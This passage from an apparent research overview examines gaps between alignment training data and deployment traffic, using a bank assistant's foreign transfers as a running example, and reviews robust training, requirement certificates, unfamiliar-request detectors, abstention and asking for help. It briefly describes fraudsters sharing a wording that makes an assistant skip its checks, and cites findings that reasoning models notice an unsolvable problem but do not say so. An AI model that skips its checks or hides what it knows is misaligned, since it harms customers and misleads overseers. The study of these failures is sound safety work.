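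All these calculations assume that users come across gaps by accident, but some people look for them. Suppose 1% of the company's requests come from people trying to steal money, and one of them discovers a wording that makes the assistant skip its checks. Once the others copy it, the overall failure rate rises to about 1%, even if ordinary customers would use that wording once in a billion requests. A random sample of past traffic would almost certainly not have contained it. A small uncovered share is therefore little reassurance against deliberate misuse, and the effort needed to find a failure matters more.

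### Robust training

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among a set of distributions close to the training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies it to prompt shift. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, and a radius ρ sets the largest shift to prepare for. At each update, the algorithm takes a batch of training examples, gives more weight to those the model does worst on, within the limit set by ρ, and trains on the reweighted batch.

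The table shows the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2B on the RewardBench benchmark, after training on 400,000 items from another dataset.

| Radius ρ | Average | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average is only 0.6 points above standard training, which is about the size of the statistical error. Scores on reasoning improved, but scores on difficult chat got worse, and at the largest radius the model did no better than guessing. The robust version of DPO raised scores on two other benchmarks from 69.2 to 70.6 and from 61.1 to 64.4. Those are the best results over several radii, and the best radius differed between the benchmarks, so a developer who had to choose a radius in advance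 might gain less.

This method cannot fill a gap in the training data, because its algorithm can reweight only the examples in each batch. In the running example, moving from the company's training shares to its deployment shares shifts 20% of the probability, so a radius of 0.2 just includes the real deployment distribution. But transfers are 0.1% of the training data, so about 94% of batches of 64 examples contain none. If the data contained no transfers, the algorithm would never have any to reweight. Mandal and colleagues' convergence theorem for policy training assumes that every prompt has a positive probability in the training data, which excludes this case.

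Xu and colleagues address shifts in preferences with two robust versions of DPO. One, KLDPO, reweights existing examples and so has the same limitation. The other, WDPO, adds a penalty when a small change to an example would change the loss a lot. This could help with requests that differ slightly from the training data, but it doesn't show the model how to handle a different kind of request. The theory behind both methods assumes good feature coverage under every distribution in the chosen set, so it doesn't address the missing coverage that a developer would want protection against.

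KLDPO's results are mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored up to 75% on following instructions, compared with 62% for standard DPO, and up to 24% in mathematics, compared with 3%. But its score on multistep reasoning was 36% or lower, compared with 44% for standard DPO. Standard DPO scored 6% to 8% in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, so part of KLDPO's gain may come from avoiding damage that standard DPO did to the larger model.

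In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) reweight difficult passages within the model's own responses. Reweighting raised accuracy by 4.4 points on a mathematics test and 2.7 points on a coding test, compared with the same method without it, but plain supervised fine-tuning did as well on the coding test. The method can make a model more reliable on its training prompts, but it does not add new ones.

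### Sampling requirements instead of situations

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a model on some requirements and testing whether it meets others, freshly drawn. A requirement consists of a way to score behaviour, a distribution of examples, and the worst acceptable average score. For instance, a company might allow its assistant to send a payment twice in no more than one in 10,000 cases where the bank's system times out. The "mis-alignment gap" is how much worse the model's violations are on requirements in general than on those it trained on.

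Their simplest certificate works as follows:

1. Fix the model, then draw requirements at random from the chosen distribution.
2. For each one, draw fresh examples and calculate the model's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Accept the model only if it meets every requirement in the sample.

A model that passes a test of 600 requirements with 35 examples each, 21,000 in total, violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1, with 95% confidence. These figures do not depend on the model's size or how it was trained, but a developer who changes the model after seeing the results needs a new sample. A margin of 0.1 is also far too coarse for the requirement about double payments, where the company cares about a rate of one in 10,000. A smaller margin requires many more examples, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

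This approach has an advantage for severe cases because a requirement about a rare hazard can have a large weight even if the hazard almost never occurs in ordinary traffic. Good results elsewhere also cannot compensate for violating that requirement.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the requirements are drawn from. If nobody at the company thinks of foreign transfers, no requirement mentions them, and the assistant can pass all 600 requirements while mishandling every foreign transfer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones. They warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model under test. If the agent adapts its proposals to the model's behaviour, it also breaks the proofs' assumption that samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

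The framework thus replaces one coverage problem with another. This may be progress, because people find it easier to list what they want than every situation that could arise. But how many requirements a model must be trained on before it satisfies new ones is an open question. The framework's training method guarantees success only on the training requirements. It also assumes that a single model can satisfy almost all requirements with some room to spare, and conflicts between requirements, like those in OpenAI's Model Spec, would prevent this.

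### Detecting unfamiliar requests

If a system could recognise an unfamiliar request, it could decline it or pass it to a person. Recognising one is easiest when the system has a narrow task. *AP-OOD* (2026) develops a detector for models that summarise or translate, and gives the example of a news summariser that receives a recipe. For a general assistant, it is less clear what counts as unfamiliar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that language models train on such broad web data that the line between familiar and unfamiliar input is blurred. A request can be familiar from pretraining and still be absent from the alignment data, so a detector used to find gaps in coverage should compare requests with the alignment data.

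Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) test this kind of comparison in *Trust The Typical*. Their detector learns what ordinary safe prompts look like from about 40,000 examples, none of them harmful, and flags anything unusual. The table shows how many safe prompts it flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The ranges cover two versions of the detector.

| Test set | False alarms |
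|---|---|
| Six sets of toxic text and hate speech | 2% to 21% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16% to 17% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45% to 54% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59% to 67% |
| Three other sets of requests | 59% to 88% |

Older detectors mostly had false alarm rates above 90%, so this is a clear improvement. But the results on toxic text may be too favourable. Much of that text is comments and social media posts, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, so the detector may partly be distinguishing comments from instructions. It does much worse on harmful requests, which have the same form as ordinary ones. Two of its four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so it may perform differently when one unusual request arrives among many ordinary ones.

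Suppose the company uses a detector that catches 95% of uncovered requests. In 100,000 requests, 2,000 are uncovered and it catches 1,900. If its false alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 1,960 covered requests, so about half of its flags are correct. If the false alarm rate is 45%, it flags 44,100 covered requests and only 4% of its flags are correct. If staff handle every flagged request without error, the uncovered share falls from 2% to 0.1%, and the overall limit on failures falls from 2.003% to about 0.1%.

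That calculation assumes the detector will catch 95% of unusual requests that the developer has not seen. A detector that catches 95% of the unusual requests in a benchmark may still miss those in the actual gap.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many detectors rely on a trained model's internal features or its uncertainty, neither of which directly measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A model trained only to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn the difference between cats and dogs. Given one image of a dog and one familiar image, a detector using that model's features rated the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty is also unreliable, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input and confident about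 an unfamiliar one.

Larger models often contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, but it was hard to pick out. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images did not work well for others, so a developer would have to know the gap in advance to choose them. Li and colleagues also found that larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem.

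This evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. Language models learn many more distinctions, but it is still hard to know which ones matter. The company's customers may request domestic and foreign transfers in almost the same words, so a detector that compares text would probably rate a foreign transfer as familiar.

### Declining and asking for help

A model also has to act on its uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing details or a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. A well-written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution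 but do not say so in their answers. In such cases, the difficulty is getting the model to use information it already has.

Instead of declining a task, an agent can ask a person for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could recover this information by asking the right questions. When given all the information, four leading models of the time solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

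The drop exaggerates how rarely the models asked, because failing to obtain one piece of missing information is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing pieces on the database tasks, but no model obtained more than 36% on the programming tasks. The benchmark tests whether an agent notices missing information, not whether it notices that it lacks training for a situation.

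One of its results applies directly to trajectory coverage. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the description of a database task and could not explore the database, the share of missing pieces of information it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only during the work, so checking only the user's first message would miss many of the situations in which an agent should ask for help. Asking good questions seems to be trainable. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-chosen questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

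Theoretical results show what asking for help can achieve under ideal conditions. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it has learned in similar ones. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that assigns a negative value to novelty, much like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. This agent's mentors need to know only one safe action in each situation, and they also step in less and less often.

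The first guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If a situation is described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. The result proves that safe learning is possible in principle, given a valid measure of similarity, but it does not provide a practical method for language models.

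### Collecting data in the gap

Reweighting, detection and asking for help all leave the gap in the data. The direct remedy is to collect data there, and requests that the assistant passes to staff are a natural source. If the company's staff handle foreign transfers for the first few weeks, they produce demonstrations and a sample of real customer requests. The company can train on some of these cases and reserve others as tests. The tests should closely resemble the uncovered requests, but the most useful training examples need not, as the advice on ethical dilemmas showed.

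A few well-chosen tests can provide as much evidence as thousands of random ones. Kaur calculates that if a flawed model fails a test 90% of the time and a sound one fails it 10% of the time, passing once multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. A developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if a flawed model fails on one in 1,000 of them and a sound one on one in 2,000. For the company, a good test might simulate a foreign transfer in which the bank's system times out after the assistant submits the payment. A test that nearly every model fails is much less useful because it barely distinguishes a flawed model from a sound one.

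Until it has such evidence, the company can limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by capping the size of foreign transfers or requiring a person to approve them. It can relax these limits as the results come in. However, the cases a detector sends to staff are a biased sample, because they include only requests it flagged as unusual. Staff also need to check a random sample of the requests it let through to find the gaps it misses.
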